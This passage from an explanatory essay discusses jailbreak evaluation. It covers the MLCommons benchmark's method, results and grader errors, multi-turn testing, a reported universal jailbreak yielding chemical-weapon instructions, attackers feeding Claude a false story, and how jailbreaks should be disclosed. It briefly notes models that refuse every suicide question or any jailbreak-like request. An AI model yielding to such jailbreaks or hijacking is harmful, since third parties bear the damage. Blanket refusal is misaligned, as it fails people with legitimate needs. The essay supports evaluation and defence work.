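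People who build and test model-level safeguards can reply, first, that some content is harmful in almost any context. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, call child sexual exploitation the only category in their test whose content has no lawful purpose. They also point out that a lack of specialised knowledge keeps attackers from the worst weapons. A model that refuses to provide this knowledge withholds something scarce and hinders few honest people.

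Models can also use more context than a single message provides. In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic gives the example of a user who says he wants to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. According to Business Standard, each question may look harmless, while the whole conversation can reveal a romance scam aimed at vulnerable people. A model that considers the whole conversation could refuse this user without refusing everyone who asks for dating advice. This works only if the user's messages reveal his intent. The operators of GTG-1002 told Claude a consistent false story, and more conversation would not necessarily have exposed it.

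A model's own behaviour still matters when other safeguards surround it. Maple and colleagues expect the safeguards and model together to resist jailbreaks better than the model alone, and better still if the model itself is robust. They haven't tested this yet, but it's plausible, because an attacker would have to defeat both the model and the safeguards with the same input.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about scams, propaganda and much of hacking, where a dangerous request can be identical to an innocent one. Their argument is weaker for the rare requests that only a few specialists have a good reason to make. The argument applies most clearly to manipulated assistants. Whether an assistant should forward an email depends on who asked it to, so testing what a model is willing to write can't show whether an assistant is safe.

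### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, published its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. It doesn't invent attacks. Maple and colleagues took twelve known ones and applied them to 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. They sent each request to eight open-weight models in plain form, sent the same models versions of it rewritten as jailbreaks, and compared the results:

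resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers to jailbreaks

A grader made of several language models scores each answer from 0 to 2 on legitimisation, which is whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and on enablement, which is whether it gives practical help. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe, so an answer that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it fails, as it should. Enablement resembles uplift but is much easier to measure, because it needs no comparison group.

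The team dropped one attack because the grader couldn't assess it properly. These are some of the results for the other eleven:

| Kind of harm | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
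| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven kinds | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The models refused plain requests about violence and weapons most reliably, but jailbreaks weakened those refusals more than any others. Testing only plain requests would therefore have made some of the most serious harms look least likely. The size of the gaps is less certain. The 1.56% for violent crimes represents three unsafe answers out of 192, from 24 requests put to each of eight models. The researchers also chose requests that had already drawn unsafe answers from at least two models in a trial run, so the percentages don't describe harmful requests in general.

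The grader is a bigger problem. When Maple and colleagues compared it with human labels, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, so nobody can use them to correct its results. A grader that flagged 37.9% of safe answers would flag at least that share of the benchmark, even if every answer were safe. This one flagged only 18.65%. Presumably the benchmark contains a larger share of plain refusals, which are easy to grade, than the human-labelled sample did. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as precise, and they won't publish results for each model and kind of harm until they can attach proper margins of error.

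Three of the larger models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests. The models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand them, or the grader may have failed to understand the answers. A model could also have learned to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, whether or not the request is harmful. Researchers could test for this by applying the same jailbreaks to harmless requests and checking whether the model refuses those too.

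Evtimov's criticism applies to the benchmark, since this version covers neither conversations nor agents. It also tests only open-weight models, partly so that MLCommons could keep its prompts from the developers. Someone who wants harmful content can often remove such a model's refusals, so its resistance to jailbreaks protects third parties less than the same resistance would in a closed model. The results are more useful to a company that wants to build a chatbot on one of these models.

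### From single messages to conversations

Anthropic's November paper addresses the gap MLCommons left. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan, 2026) quotes the paper's argument that people extract harmful information gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth. Anthropic recommends having one model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says, so that each conversation develops differently. The tested model fails the whole conversation if any of its replies is inappropriate.

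This is closer to what GAO's investigators did, but the scores need careful interpretation. If each reply has an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, a model would fail about 26% of 15-reply conversations (1 − 0.98^15 ≈ 0.26), even if the user had no strategy. This may explain some of the difference between single messages and conversations in Cisco's results. To find out how much gradual persuasion adds, testers could compare each conversation with as many separate attempts as it has replies. By the same arithmetic, a grader that wrongly flags 2% of safe replies would fail about 26% of safe conversations of this length.

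An attacker may collect several acceptable answers and combine them into something dangerous. A rule that judges each reply separately can also miss this, so evaluators have to grade the conversation as a whole.

Anthropic also criticises refusal rates as a measure. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on many tests, yet someone in crisis may need a sympathetic answer and directions to human help. The company recommends measuring wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers, and asking experts in each subject what a good answer would be. But experts may disagree. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because some put safety first and others prioritised keeping the person engaged or cultural context. Such disagreements can arise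 without an attacker, so better defences against jailbreaks wouldn't resolve them.

Anthropic both tests and sells its own models, so it benefits if people accept its view of what a good test is. But its advice here would mostly make the tests harder to pass.

### Who should hear about a new jailbreak

Researchers who find a serious jailbreak also have to decide whom to tell. In AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, argue that these researchers often have no good option. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he sent the company behind Grok a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that elicit help with such weapons, but participants must sign agreements that bar them from discussing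 their findings without permission, even after the company fixes the flaw. The agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can report a jailbreak without such an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have settled the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government's June order, and want the same terms for biology and chemistry jailbreaks.

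They also dispute Google's explanation that it has no disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. They say some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. When they tried Google's feedback button, it gave them no way to describe a method and no sign that anyone had received the report. They acknowledge that secrecy has a purpose, since criminals could use a published jailbreak before the developer fixes it. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a deadline passes. Researchers could tell governments at any time.

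For the longer term, the two writers propose an independent clearing house modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has taken reports of software flaws and coordinated repairs since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected company at once and publish statistics. In July 2026, university researchers released a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT itself. Both writers find jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better treatment of people who do, but they base their account of the agreements on the programmes' own terms, which they quote.

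This system assumes that somebody can fix the flaw. The developer of an open-weight model can't update the copies people have already downloaded, so no deadline makes publication safe. That may matter little for harmful content, because users can often remove the model's refusals anyway. It matters more when the flaw lets an outsider hijack assistants built on the model, since each operator has to install a new version or add its own protection.

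Another reason Maple and colleagues withhold their prompts is that developers could train on them and improve their scores without improving their models. They let approved auditors inspect the material instead. JailbreakBench, an earlier benchmark, requires people who submit attacks to publish them so that others can repeat the tests. Testing with harmless requests would ease part of this conflict, because publishing them wouldn't give criminals harmful requests to copy, although the text used to disguise them could still be dangerous.

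### Which questions keep their value

If open-weight models came to match closed ones at every harmful task and attackers could run them easily, better safeguards on closed models would prevent much less misuse, consistent with the substitution argument. The table shows what this assumption would mean for the main research questions.

| Research question | Threat it serves | Does its value survive? |
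|---|---|---|
| Does a variation on a known jailbreak succeed more often? | Harmful content | Hardly, and it is small already |
| Can anyone break a closed model's safeguard that its makers call robust? | Harmful content | Mostly lost for preventing misuse; the lessons about control remain |
| Do refusals hold up through a realistic conversation? | Harmful content; also manipulation, when a user attacks a company's chatbot | Partly, for users who never set up an open model and for companies that run chatbots |
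| How much does a model add to an attacker's means? | Harmful content | Yes; it becomes central to decisions about releasing models |
| Can a developer keep dangerous abilities out of a model that anyone can modify? | Harmful content | Yes, and it rises |
| Can a stranger's text take over an agent, and how much damage can follow? | Manipulation | Yes, because the attacker still needs the victim's agent |
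| How much do manipulated answers change what people buy or believe? | Manipulation | Yes |
| Why does training fail to make a model keep a rule, even a harmless one? | Both, indirectly | Yes, and open models make it easier to study |
| How often do automated graders misjudge an answer? | Both | Yes, wherever people still rely on the tests |
| How should researchers report a flaw that affects several companies? | Both | Less for harmful content; fully for hijacked assistants |
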